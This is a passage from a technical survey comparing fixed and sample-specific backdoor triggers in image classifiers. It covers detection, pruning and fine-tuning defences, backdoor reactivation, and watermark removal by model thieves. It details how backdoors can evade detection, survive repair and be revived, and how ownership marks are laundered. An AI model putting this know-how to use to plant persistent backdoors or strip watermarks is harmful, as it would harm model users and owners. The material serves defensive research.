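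The attacker does not compute the variants from the image, so they are not sample-specific, but a defender who collected several triggered images might easily mistake them for sample-specific triggers. The defender cannot conclude from varied triggers that the network learned from varied triggers, or that no fixed pattern would work. Each successful Lilith variant is a fixed pattern that works on most images, so in principle inversion has many targets to find.

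Feng and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse or any other inversion method as a detector, so it is unknown whether such a method would find a trigger. They warn that suppressing one trigger may leave others active. Retraining a model to ignore a single recovered pattern could therefore make the repair look more complete than it is.

### Which comparisons isolate sample-specificity

Most comparisons between a fixed patch and a sample-specific trigger change several things at once. The comparisons with the clearest results change fewer.

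| Comparison | What changes | Result with Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets and ISSBA | Sample-specificity, visibility and trigger size | Usually a lower anomaly index for ISSBA |
| BadNets and the full input-aware attack | Sample-specificity, trigger size, near-miss training and control of the training | Detects BadNets, misses the input-aware attack |
| Input-aware attack without and with the cross-trigger mode | Near-miss training, and with it reusability | Detects the first, misses the second |
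| WaNet without and with the noise mode | Near-miss training; the warping field is fixed in both | Detects the first, misses the second |
| BadNets without and with GRASP | Near-miss training; the patch is fixed in both | AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.55 |

The first two comparisons cannot isolate the effect of sample-specificity. The input-aware attack without the cross-trigger mode comes closer to isolating it, and that attack is easily detected, which suggests that varying the trigger pattern alone does not protect a backdoored model from detection.

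GRASP shows that a trigger can evade Neural Cleanse without being sample-specific. It does not change the patch's size or visibility, and the patch does not depend on the image, yet detection falls almost to chance.

It remains unclear whether non-reusable triggers offer any protection beyond that of requiring a precise trigger. Researchers could test this by training one model with a GRASP patch and another with input-aware triggers of the same size and noise tolerance, then searching both from many starting points with the best available optimiser. If non-reusability adds protection, the search should eventually recover the patch but find no small pattern that works across images in the input-aware model.

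## Removal that does not need the trigger

Some removal methods retrain the model to ignore a reconstructed trigger, so they cannot be used if the defender cannot reconstruct it. Many others never search for the trigger. They use the model and some clean images, and rely on a difference between the parts of the network that the backdoor uses and those that ordinary images use. A sample-specific trigger should resist these methods only if it makes that difference smaller.

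### Pruning

The pruning tests of the input-aware attack and ISSBA used only the first half of Fine-Pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean images. In the full method described in *Fine-Pruning*, the defender then fine-tunes the pruned network by training it a little longer on clean images.

Pruning and fine-tuning each make up for a weakness in the other. Neurons that are inactive on clean images don't affect the error on those images, so fine-tuning alone tends to leave their weights unchanged, but pruning removes them. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into active neurons, pruning misses it, but fine-tuning changes those neurons and may overwrite it. The combined method eliminated most backdoors that had a single target label. In an attack on traffic signs where any wrong label counted as a success, it cut the success rate from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% if the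 attacker had prepared for pruning.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* proposes ANP, in which the defender slightly changes the neurons' weights in whatever way most increases the error on clean images. In a backdoored network, this tends to produce the target label, the effect that BAN uses for detection. The defender then removes the neurons most sensitive to such changes, regardless of how active they are.

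In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), or RNP, the defender first trains the model to make more mistakes on clean images. This mainly disrupts the neurons needed for ordinary recognition, because clean images hardly activate the backdoor. The defender then tries to restore accuracy by adjusting how much each group of neurons contributes, and prunes the groups that the recovery leaves out because they are probably part of the backdoor.

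All of these methods require the backdoor to depend on a limited set of neurons that the model does not need for clean images. They do not require different images to carry the same trigger. Li and colleagues argued that sample-specific backdoors fail to meet the neuron requirement because their triggers are complicated to recognise, but a backdoor with a complicated fixed trigger could fail to meet it too.

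### Fine-tuning that forces the network to change

Fine-tuning can fail because the model already classifies the clean images well, which leaves little error to correct. Wu and colleagues observed this with an attack that poisons only images already in the target class. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model correctly classified 99% of the clean images set aside for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning barely changed its activations. At 10%, it correctly classified only 92% of them, and fine-tuning changed the network much more and weakened the backdoor. They also found that, for several methods based on fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) after the defence first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply, so poisoning more images can make a backdoor easier to remove.

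More elaborate methods are designed to change the network even when its error on clean images is low. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), or NAD, uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher. The defender trains the original model to match the teacher's attention maps, which show how strongly each area of an image activates a layer. This assumes that the trigger affects the teacher's attention maps less than the original's. If fine-tuning has left the backdoor intact in the teacher, the original model may keep it too.

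In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) say that Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) lowers accuracy and still leaves a noticeable attack success rate. They propose matching the relationships between attention maps as well as the maps themselves. Across six attacks, they report an attack success rate that was, in the best case, 94.85% lower than NAD's.

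NAD's results also depend on its settings. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, found that NAD reduced the accuracy of a BadNets traffic-sign model to 15%. They attribute this to NAD's usual preparation of the training images, which includes random flipping and can completely change a sign's meaning. This may also explain why NAD ruined the traffic-sign model in the BppAttack experiments, which used the default settings.

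FT-SAM, from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), relies on the observation that neurons involved in a backdoor often have unusually large weights. At each training step, the defender finds the small change to the weights that would most increase the error, then updates the model to classify clean images correctly even with that change. FT-SAM allows larger changes to larger weights, which tends to shrink those weights.

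*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), or FST, acts on the final layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. The defender minimises

ℓ(y, w · φ(x)) + α · ⟨w, w₀⟩

Here φ(x) denotes the features of a clean image x, w the final layer's weights and w₀ their original values. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones. If the original weights for a class are (3, 4), keeping them gives 3 · 3 + 4 · 4 = 25, while replacing them with (4, −3), a vector of the same length at a right angle to the original, gives 0. FST keeps the overall length of the weights fixed, so the penalty can change only their direction.

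Once the final layer's weights have changed direction, the earlier layers have to change the features they produce for clean images so that those images still get the right labels. The defender hopes that the trigger's features will then no longer lead to the target label. Pushing the backdoor's features away from those of clean images would be more direct, but the defender cannot produce the backdoor's features without the trigger.

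None of these fine-tuning methods requires the same trigger pattern in every image, and FST doesn't require the backdoor to use separate neurons either. A trigger that varies between images therefore has no obvious advantage over a fixed one against these methods.

### One perturbation for every image

I-BAU, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, is the closest of these defences to trigger inversion, so non-reusable triggers ought to cause it the most trouble. The defender solves

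min over θ, max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

where θ is the model's weights, L is the error and C limits the size of δ, a single perturbation that the defender adds to all n clean images. The inner search looks for the δ that causes the most error. The outer one changes the weights so that the images get their correct labels despite it. Adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples, has the same form but computes a separate perturbation for each image.

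I-BAU constrains its shared perturbation less than Neural Cleanse constrains its pattern. The perturbation need not cover a small area, and Zeng and colleagues recommend a generous size limit because it has little effect on benign accuracy. The perturbation also need not send every image to one target label, since the search only tries to make the correct labels less likely. The defender can train against it without first deciding whether it looks like a planted trigger.

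The simplest way to solve the problem would be to find a perturbation, train against it and repeat. When Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times, the ASR fell slowly and erratically. I-BAU also accounts for how the perturbation would change in response to the weights. Writing H for the average error, the gradient it follows is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first term measures the effect of changing the weights while the perturbation stays the same. The second adds the effect of the weights on the perturbation. If the inner search had reached an exact maximum inside the size limit, ∂H/∂δ would be zero, and so would the second term. In practice the search stops early, so the second term helps correct for an imperfect perturbation.

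These are the results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Benign accuracy before → after I-BAU | ASR before → after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.94% → 83.35% | 98.28% → 12.30% |
| Blended attack | 84.82% → 82.30% | 99.78% → 12.96% |
| WaNet | 94.36% → 92.86% | 99.62% → 10.80% |
| Input-aware attack | 87.28% → 86.46% | 99.20% → 9.58% |

Zeng and colleagues treat an ASR near 10% as random guessing among ten classes. They used a smaller network for the two fixed triggers than for the other attacks, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the input-aware backdoor clearly survived no better than BadNets, even though I-BAU searches for a single perturbation shared by all images.

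Zeng and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation to future work. A large shared perturbation may produce the activations that input-aware triggers have in common, even though no small pattern of pixels can. FeatureRE found such common activations inside the network. Alternatively, the shared perturbation may not matter much, and further training on the defender's images may be enough. This is consistent with Xu, Liu and colleagues' finding that ordinary fine-tuning cut the input-aware attack's ASR to 0.46%.

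The FT-SAM experiments help to separate these explanations because they compare I-BAU with ordinary fine-tuning on the same input-aware attack.

| Defence | Benign accuracy | ASR of the input-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.15% | 68.53% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.08% | 66.97% |
| NAD | 93.13% | 84.92% |
| ANP | 91.58% | 63.79% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.07% | 20.81% |
| I-BAU | 90.72% | 10.62% |
| FT-SAM | 93.31% | 1.47% |

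Fine-tuning hardly helped here and NAD made the backdoor stronger, but I-BAU removed most of it, which suggests that the shared perturbation contributed. Fine-Pruning also worked fairly well, unlike the pruning step that Nguyen and Tran tested alone.

The starting ASR of 68.53% calls for caution, since Nguyen and Tran reported 99.32% on CIFAR-10. The attack seems to have worked less well in this model, and its designers might have planted it differently. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the same kind of attack in the test by Xu, Liu and colleagues, but barely affected it in this one. How the model was trained or fine-tuned can evidently matter more than the type of trigger, so a single failed repair is weak evidence that sample-specific triggers are hard to remove.

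### Fixed and sample-specific triggers after fine-tuning

In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) compared fixed and sample-specific triggers under the same fine-tuning defences and proposed their own density-aware sample-specific attack, also called DSA. The defender had clean images equal to 2% of the training set. The table shows ASR before and after FST at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
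|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 100% → 5.3% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Blended attack | Fixed picture | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 4.5% |
| Adap-Blend | Fixed picture | 95.4% → 3.6% | 100% → 6.8% |
| ISSBA | Noise computed from each image | 98.1% → 0.1% | 99.9% → 1.4% |
| BppAttack | Rounding errors that depend on the image | 98.3% → 0.2% | 93.4% → 0.1% |
| DSA | Noise computed from each image | 100% → 87.8% | 100% → 55.8% |

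FST removed ISSBA at least as completely as it removed BadNets, so being sample-specific did not protect ISSBA. Benign accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 but fell by about 4 percentage points on TinyImageNet for both attacks. ISSBA also needed more poisoned data than BadNets. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10 with no defence, ISSBA worked on only 48.3% of images, while BadNets worked on nearly all.

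Weaker forms of fine-tuning give less uniform results. FE-tuning retrains the layers that produce the features but not the final layer. FT-init resets the final layer to random values before retraining the whole network. At the same poisoning rate of 5%, the remaining ASRs were as follows.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, FE-tuning | CIFAR-10, FT-init | Traffic signs, FE-tuning | Traffic signs, FT-init |
|---|---|---|---|---|
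| BadNets | 2.5% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Blended attack | 10.9% | 58.1% | 84.7% | 62.7% |
| ISSBA | 8.4% | 38.4% | 90.1% | 88.4% |
| BppAttack | 0.4% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| DSA | 75.1% | 99.9% | 74.8% | 69.1% |

Persistence does not follow the distinction between fixed and sample-specific triggers in these results. On traffic signs, ISSBA's sample-specific trigger was much harder to remove than BadNets' fixed patch, but the blended trigger, which is the same on every image, was also persistent there and outlasted ISSBA on CIFAR-10. BppAttack's pixel changes depend on the image, yet it was about as easy to remove as BadNets. Its trigger also covers the whole image, so coverage alone doesn't determine persistence either.

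The exact numbers need independent confirmation. Wang, Li and Wong ran all the tests themselves and had an interest in showing that DSA outlasts its rivals. They describe FE-tuning in one place as retraining the feature layers and in another as retraining only the final layer. Neither of their descriptions of FST mentions the penalty that turns the final layer's weights, so it is unclear whether they implemented the method as designed. Several results for BadNets on traffic signs match the CIFAR-10 values exactly, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

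### Backdoors where clean images are rare

Wang, Li and Wong argue that a backdoor's persistence depends on its position relative to clean data. Fine-tuning on clean images can correct the network where such images are common, but provides little correction where they are rare. If triggered images produce features unlike those of any clean image, fine-tuning may leave the network's response to them almost unchanged.

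The mathematics starts with the poisoned training set, which mixes clean and triggered images. Let p(x) be how common an image x is among clean images, q(x) how common it is among triggered ones, and ρ the poisoning rate. A clean classifier gives x the target label with probability c(x). An ideal classifier trained on the mixture gives it the target label with probability

[(1 − ρ) · p(x) · c(x) + ρ · q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) · p(x) + ρ · q(x)]

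For example, suppose the poisoning rate is 5% and the clean classifier would never give x the target label. If x is equally common among clean and triggered images, the classifier gives it the target label with probability 5%, because there are 19 correctly labelled examples for every poisoned one. If x is 100 times rarer among clean images than among triggered ones, the probability rises to 84%.

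The attacker wants triggered images to receive the target label and clean ones to keep their own. Both are easier to achieve when the density ratio p(x)/q(x) is small at triggered images and large at clean ones. DSA estimates this ratio with one network while it trains another to generate noise for each image. The noise can change a pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255. The attacker only has to poison the data.

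This derivation explains how to plant an effective backdoor without harming benign accuracy. It does not model fine-tuning, so the claim about persistence is an additional hypothesis. The formula also compares images, while Wang, Li and Wong's explanation concerns the network's features. Being rare among clean images at the pixel level cannot be enough for a trigger's backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Hardly any clean photograph has a white square in exactly the right corner, yet fine-tuning usually removes the BadNets backdoor.

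Part of DSA's persistence may come from noise that fools the network as an ordinary adversarial perturbation, without the backdoor. DSA's objective includes a term that favors noise that makes a clean classifier output the target label. On CIFAR-10, the clean classifier used to design the noise had the same architecture as the victim's network, so the noise is more likely to work on both. Some triggered images might therefore get the target label even if the defender had removed the backdoor completely.

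This is consistent with an experiment in which Wang, Li and Wong designed the noise with smaller, weaker clean classifiers. Without a defence, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the ASR after FE-tuning fell from 78.7% with the largest network to 12.9% with the smallest, and the ASR after FST fell from 87.1% to 43.9%. Noise designed with a better classifier may place the backdoor better, as Wang, Li and Wong suggest, or it may be a better adversarial perturbation.

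Adversarial weakness is unlikely to explain all of the attack's remaining success, though. The ASR after FT-init stayed above 98% even for noise designed with the smallest network. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after FST fell from 87.8% to 60.2% when the poisoning rate dropped from 5% to 0.5%, so the poisoned training images must have contributed. Adding DSA's noise to the inputs of a clean model of the same type would show how much of the remaining success needs a backdoor, but the published tests don't include this comparison.

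DSA also withstood pruning on CIFAR-10. Fine-Pruning disabled it only after removing almost all 512 filters, by which point benign accuracy had collapsed. RNP found almost no neurons to prune in the DSA model, but it neutralised all the other attacks tested, including ISSBA, an earlier sample-specific attack. Varying the trigger may give the attacker more freedom to choose where triggered images end up in feature space, but ISSBA does not use that freedom to resist fine-tuning.

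### Independent comparisons

BackdoorBench is the largest check on results of this kind, with 11,492 combinations of attack and defence across four datasets and four network designs. It is not entirely independent, because some of its developers also worked on ISSBA and FT-SAM. It also cannot directly confirm the FST results, because FST is not among the 32 defences it implements.

In its overall results, however, the blended attack, which uses a fixed trigger, resisted most of the defences. This is evidence that sample-specific triggers are not, in general, the hardest to remove. Most defences did noticeably worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes, so success on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger problems.

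ANP and I-BAU did relatively well against all but a few attacks at every poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10%. But Wu and colleagues found that pruning methods such as ANP are very sensitive to how much the defender prunes. NAD damaged benign accuracy when it matched the teacher too closely, and left the blended backdoor in place when it matched too loosely. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they have to choose these settings without being able to measure the attack success rate.

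Wu and colleagues also measured how sharply the error on triggered images rises when the model's weights change slightly. The rise was often very sharp for the input-aware attack, ISSBA and WaNet. It was gentler for several fixed triggers that cover the whole image, but very sharp for BadNets, which also uses a fixed trigger. A backdoor with a sharp rise should be easier to disrupt by fine-tuning, because a small change in the weights is enough to break it. Wu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and sharpness at the starting point does not determine where fine-tuning will take the weights, but the result is another reason to doubt that sample-specific triggers are especially durable.

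Xu, Liu and colleagues' repair tests on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. Ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated the input-aware attack and WaNet but left both fixed triggers largely intact. The BadNets result is hard to reconcile with Wang, Li and Wong's, where even the weaker methods reduced BadNets' ASR to 26% or less on the same dataset. Because results can differ this much between papers, comparisons across them are unreliable, and comparisons within each paper deserve more weight. The evidence is least settled for ISSBA, which withstood the original pruning test and some weak fine-tuning, but not FST or RNP.

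### Backdoors that return after removal

A low ASR after repair shows only that the original trigger no longer works. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) argues that the original backdoor often remains in the model in a weakened form, and that an attacker can reactivate it without changing the weights. The attacker searches for a single small change that, when added to many images already carrying the trigger, makes the repaired model return the target label again.

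An attacker with full access to the repaired model can calculate this change from the model's gradients. One who can only submit images and observe the outputs can search for it by trial and error. An attacker with neither option can apply the same kind of defence to their own copy of the backdoored model, find a change that works there, and use it on the defender's model.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) shows that a backdoor can return quickly if an attacker fine-tunes the repaired model on very few poisoned images, which suggests that the repair left the model close to its backdoored state. The paper proposes moving the weights further from that state during repair. FST has a similar aim for the final layer, but forcing that layer to change does not guarantee that the rest of the network will move far enough.

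Neither approach depends on whether the original trigger was fixed or sample-specific. In the first, every image keeps its own trigger and the attacker searches only for the additional change. In the second, the poisoned images can carry whatever triggers the attacker used originally. A sample-specific backdoor might be easier to revive if its triggers produce a strong common signature, or harder if the extra change disturbs the match between each trigger and its image. A comparison between BadNets and the input-aware attack would need repaired models with the same remaining ASR, because otherwise the effect of the trigger type could not be separated from how well the repair worked.

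These findings weaken claims of complete removal, whatever the type of trigger. The repairs that cut ISSBA's success rate to 0.1% or the input-aware attack's to 1.5% disabled the triggers, but low success rates alone do not prove that the backdoor is completely gone.

### Cleaning the image instead of the model

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and try to destroy the trigger in each image. SampDetox does this by adding noise to an image and then restoring it with a network trained to remove noise. The trigger can differ between images, but the processing must damage it more than the object being classified.

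When Wang, Li and Wong applied SampDetox to CIFAR-10, the ASR fell to 1.48% for ISSBA, 1.93% for the blended attack and 2.23% for BadNets. Benign accuracy was between 88% and 90% for all three. The differences in ASR are too small to suggest that either sample-specific or fixed triggers are harder to remove. DSA's ASR was 16.97%, the highest of the seven attacks tested, but far below its 87.8% after FST. DSA's noise is faint, so processing the image removes much of the trigger even when fine-tuning the model does not remove the backdoor.

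## Backdoors used as ownership marks, where a thief does the removing

An owner can plant a backdoor in a model or dataset to detect theft or unauthorised use, and the person trying to remove it is then a thief. The owner has to convince a third party, such as a court, that a suspect model responds to the trigger because of theft and not by chance. An ordinary attacker doesn't have to prove anything, so a trigger that works for an attacker may not suit an owner.

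### Marking a model

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, collected 100 abstract pictures, gave each a random label, and trained a classifier on them together with its ordinary images. Their mark has no trigger function, since an owner needs only a fixed list of pictures, while an attacker needs a trigger that works on new images. On CIFAR-10, the marked model gave all 100 pictures their assigned labels, while an unmarked model did so for only 7%. The marked model was just as accurate on ordinary images.

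The proof of ownership relies on commitments. Once the owner commits to a value, the owner cannot change it, and nobody else can read it until the owner reveals it.

1. Before any dispute, the owner commits to every picture and label and publishes the commitments with a date, for example on a blockchain.
2. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments for a judge, who checks them against the pictures and labels.
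3. The judge checks that none of the labels is correct for its picture, since any good model would give correct labels.
4. The judge runs the pictures through the suspect model and accepts the claim if nearly all of them get the committed labels.

The date stops a claimant from choosing pictures to fit a model they have already seen. Adi and colleagues assume that a model gives random labels to pictures that have no correct label. If so, a claimant who invents 100 pictures and labels for an unfamiliar ten-class model should get about 10 matches. The chance of 30 or more matches is about 1 in 40 million.

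Adi and colleagues tested the mark against a thief with as much training data as the owner. Fine-tuning an ImageNet model on ImageNet left the mark fully intact, but retraining it for CIFAR-10 reduced the mark's success rate to 24%. An unmarked ImageNet model scored 0%, so even the weakened mark was some evidence of copying.

### Marking a dataset

The owner of a dataset can change the images but can't control how others train on them, so the owner can use BadNets, the blended attack or ISSBA, but not the input-aware attack. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) put a fixed trigger on 10% of the images and changed their labels to a target label. To test a suspect model, the owner needs only its outputs for 100 new images from non-target classes, each submitted with and without the trigger.

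Let d be the probability the model gives the target label for the triggered copy, minus the probability for the original. The owner then calculates the statistic for a one-sided paired t-test:

t = √m · (mean of d − τ) / s

Here m is the number of image pairs, s is the standard deviation of d, and τ is the smallest increase the owner counts as evidence, which Li, Zhu and colleagues set at 0.2. The owner claims theft if the p-value, the probability of a t at least as large as the one observed when the true increase is only τ, is below 0.05. If the mean of d is 0.5 and s is 0.4, then t is 10 · 0.3 / 0.4 = 7.5, far more than the 1.66 needed.

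For BadNets marks on CIFAR-10, the average increase was at least 0.98 and the p-values were below 10⁻⁷⁶. A blended mark on ImageNet gave the weakest result, with an increase of 0.72 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Models trained without the marked data had increases close to 0 and p-values of 1, as did marked models tested with the wrong trigger. *X-Mark* (2026) uses the same kind of test to protect medical images.

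Li, Zhu and colleagues also derive how well the mark has to work. If W is the share of triggered images that get the target label, and clean images give that label a probability below β, the test succeeds when

√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) > t* · √(W − W²)

where t* is the critical value, 1.66 in the example above. With β at 0.1 and τ at 0.2, the mark has to work on about 38% of images if the owner tests 100 pairs, and about 50% with 20 pairs. A thief therefore has to weaken the backdoor considerably before the owner loses the ability to prove anything. By this standard, ISSBA would have survived the weaker fine-tuning methods on traffic signs, but not FST on CIFAR-10.

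If the suspect model returns only labels, the owner uses a Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks. This test is weaker, with p-values of up to 0.018 on ImageNet. Li, Zhu and colleagues recommend a target label near the middle of the class numbering, but that numbering is arbitrary, so counting how many triggered images get the target label seems more natural.

A dataset mark can also harm honest users, because their models learn the backdoor too and anyone who discovers the trigger can exploit it. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) proposes marks that cause unpredictable errors instead of one chosen label, so an attacker who knows the trigger has less control.

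### Avoiding false claims

A tiny p-value shows that one model responds to the trigger on many images. It does not measure how often a model trained without the mark would do the same, because the test samples images, not models. To estimate that rate, the owner also needs results from a range of models trained without the mark.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, set thresholds for eleven marking schemes that an unmarked model should exceed only 5% of the time. To do this, they generated 100 random keys for each scheme and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. For Adi and colleagues' scheme, the threshold was 15% of the pictures on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on ImageNet. For a mark made of fixed noise, the thresholds were 49% and 2%. A 5% error rate is still lenient, since an owner who checked 100 unrelated models could expect to accuse five innocent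 developers.

*Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) describes an especially unreliable mark, in which the owner trains a CIFAR-10 model to classify pictures of the handwritten digit 1 as airplanes. At some points in its training, an unmarked model also classified them as airplanes more than half the time. Because the pictures look alike and have the same label, a model tends to get them all right or all wrong, so 100 of them provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated pictures with random labels.

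### The thief's advantages and limits

A thief who steals a model usually has less data than its owner, since a thief with plenty of labelled images could train their own model. Lukas and colleagues allow the thief up to a third of the labelled training data for attacks that modify the model. Aiken and colleagues mostly allow only 0.6%, or a few dozen images per class. Someone who steals a dataset has all of it, including the marked images. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that anti-backdoor learning, which looks for poisoned images during training, could pick out their marked images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used only fixed triggers, so it is unclear whether sample-specific triggers would have hidden the marked images.

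A thief can also accept some loss of accuracy. Lukas and colleagues count a removal as successful if accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points. Aiken and colleagues argue that a larger loss may be worthwhile if the stolen model is still better than one the thief could train from scratch.

A thief can assume that the model has a backdoor, whereas a defender must first detect it. A trigger that keeps Neural Cleanse's anomaly index below 2 therefore protects an owner less than it protects an attacker. However, the thief cannot measure whether the removal worked, because only the owner can test the mark.

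### Laundering a marked network

In Aiken and colleagues' removal method, the thief reconstructs the trigger with Neural Cleanse's search. The thief then applies both of Neural Cleanse's repairs, first disabling the neurons that respond most to the recovered patterns and then retraining the network to ignore those patterns.

Pictures such as the digit have no correct label in an object classifier, so the thief also trains the network to give the recovered patterns themselves the label that seems least likely to be the watermark's target label. These are the results on CIFAR-10 after one round.

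| Mark | Accuracy before → after | Mark success before → after | Success in an unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text over part of the image | 90.2% → 87.7% | 100% → 1.4% | 5% |
| Fixed noise | 89.0% → 84.1% | 100% → 0.5% | 4% |
| Handwritten digit | 89.8% → 85.3% | 99.9% → 16% | 52% |
| Adi and colleagues' pictures | 91.9% → 84.7% | 100% → 7% | 12% |

The thief weakened all four marks until an owner could no longer distinguish the stolen model from an unmarked one. For the first three, the thief had 0.6% of the training data. Removing Adi and colleagues' mark took 10.8% of the data and lowered accuracy by 7 points, a larger drop than Lukas and colleagues' limit allowed.

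The last result is surprising, because random labels on unrelated pictures give Neural Cleanse no common trigger to find. Resetting and retraining much of the network may account for most of it. Aiken and colleagues compare their results with earlier pruning and fine-tuning, but not with their own procedure run without the recovered patterns, so it is unclear how much inversion contributed.

The pattern recovered for the text mark did not look like the text, but it was close enough to remove the mark. Aiken and colleagues suggest that a good mark should have "specificity", meaning that retraining should remove it only if the thief uses images very similar to the real key. GRASP comes close to this. It trains a network to ignore noisy copies of a fixed patch, and retraining with the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered barely weakened the backdoor. An owner could therefore make a mark harder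 to remove without giving each image its own trigger.

### Copying the model's answers

A thief can avoid the marked weights through model extraction, which means training a new network to reproduce the stolen model's answers. If the thief queries the stolen model only with clean images, the answers contain no examples of the backdoor. A sample-specific trigger has no obvious advantage over a fixed patch here, because neither would appear in those images.

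Lukas and colleagues found that extraction was the most effective way to remove most marks. It needs many images, but they can be unlabelled because the stolen model labels them. On CIFAR-10, a thief needed about 20,000 images to train a copy from scratch, or about 5,000 when starting from a network trained for another task. On ImageNet, both approaches needed at least 500,000 images, but starting from an existing network took about a quarter of the time needed to train the original model.

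None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. No single attack removed all the marks, but combinations of attacks did. On CIFAR-10, the thief could remove each mark with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points for all but one scheme.

The exception was a scheme by Jia and colleagues, where accuracy fell by three points. It adds a training term that mixes the features of marked and ordinary images, so that the same parts of the network handle both. No attack that modified the ImageNet model removed the mark. The mark also survived extraction when the copy was trained from scratch, but not when extraction started from an existing network. The scheme adds a secret pattern to images from one class, so the mark seems to persist because of where marked images end up in feature space, not because the trigger varies with the image.

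### Marks that differ for each image

Work on ownership marks seems to lack a direct comparison between sample-specific and fixed triggers. Neither Aiken and colleagues nor Lukas and colleagues make one. Li, Zhu and colleagues mention ISSBA but run their image experiments only with BadNets and the blended attack. Aiken and colleagues leave marks made by an encoder, the kind most like ISSBA, to future work.

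The closest evidence comes from three schemes with keys that differ from image to image, which Lukas and colleagues included in their comparison. One of these, Blackmarks, uses a separate adversarial example for each image. On CIFAR-10, a thief could remove the mark almost instantly, but on ImageNet it survived both forms of extraction that defeated most other marks. It failed on ImageNet when the thief trained a copy to resist adversarial examples.

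Frontier Stitching also uses adversarial examples, but trains the marked model to classify them correctly. An innocent developer who trains a model to resist such examples could end up with a model that responds the same way, and be falsely accused of theft.

The third scheme, DAWN, is designed to survive extraction. It gives wrong answers to a small share of the thief's queries, and the copied model learns these errors. Only one attack removed it on CIFAR-10, in which the thief submitted several cropped or flipped versions of each picture and averaged the answers. This suggests that a mark tied to individual images can be fragile when the images change slightly. These schemes rely on the model memorising particular pictures, not on a trigger function, so they are only a rough guide to how an input-aware mark would perform.

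*Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) argues that any mark based on wrong answers is "fundamentally flawed", even if the labels are random, because memorising wrong answers creates shortcuts that a thief can exploit. It proposes marks that rely on unusual correct answers instead. Its inversion method searches for one small perturbation that works across a set of wrongly labelled images. The idea is similar to the argument that sample-specific triggers still share a signature inside the network.

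### Keeping the trigger secret and proving its date

For a BadNets mark, the owner only has to commit to a patch and a target label. The judge can then open the commitment and stamp the patch on any images. Afterwards the owner can't rely on the mark again, because anyone who knows the patch can train the model to ignore it. The thief may even learn the patch before the trial, since the owner tests a suspect model by sending triggered images to the thief's own service, and a single saved image would reveal it.

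Adi and colleagues suggest planting several keys and revealing a different one in each dispute, although a model can hold only a limited number before its accuracy drops. They also outline a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the owner convince a verifier without revealing the rest of the key. The verifier still has to know that the hidden labels are wrong, so the owner commits to extra pictures and opens a random half. A correctly labelled picture has a 50% chance of being opened, and the chance that ten such pictures all stay unopened is about 1 in 1,000. Adi and colleagues leave a practical version of the full proof to future work.

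Non-reusable triggers could make gradual disclosure safer, because a pattern copied from one revealed image would be of little use on others. The owner could commit to a list of triggered images, keep the generator private and reveal a few images at a time. But the revealed images could still help the thief estimate the activations that the triggers share. FeatureRE found such activations in input-aware models even without triggered images.

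A list of images is also weaker evidence of ownership than a trigger function. Aiken and colleagues made an adversarial picture of a frog that both a stolen model and its laundered copy classified as a cat, and they warn that a thief could present such pictures as the thief's own mark. A dated commitment rules out pictures made after the claimant saw the suspect model, but not pictures designed in advance to fool most models that do the same task. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) examines the related problem of counterfeit marks for datasets.

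A judge would want to apply the trigger function to images that the owner did not choose. For a sample-specific mark, the owner must then hand over the generator, and if it leaks, a thief can make as many triggered images as they need to remove the mark by retraining. Committing to the generator in advance proves only when the owner made it. A dishonest claimant could train a generator to fool ordinary classifiers, commit to it, and later claim to own a competitor's model. A small patch leaves less room for this fraud because the claimant cannot adapt it to each image.

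The judge can guard against such fraud by testing the same generator's triggers on independently trained models that do the same task. If those models respond as strongly as the suspect model, the claim fails. Adi and colleagues point out that secrecy is less of a problem when the parties trust the judge, and a court could keep the generator confidential. The test would still reveal triggered images to the thief's service unless the court could obtain the suspect model.
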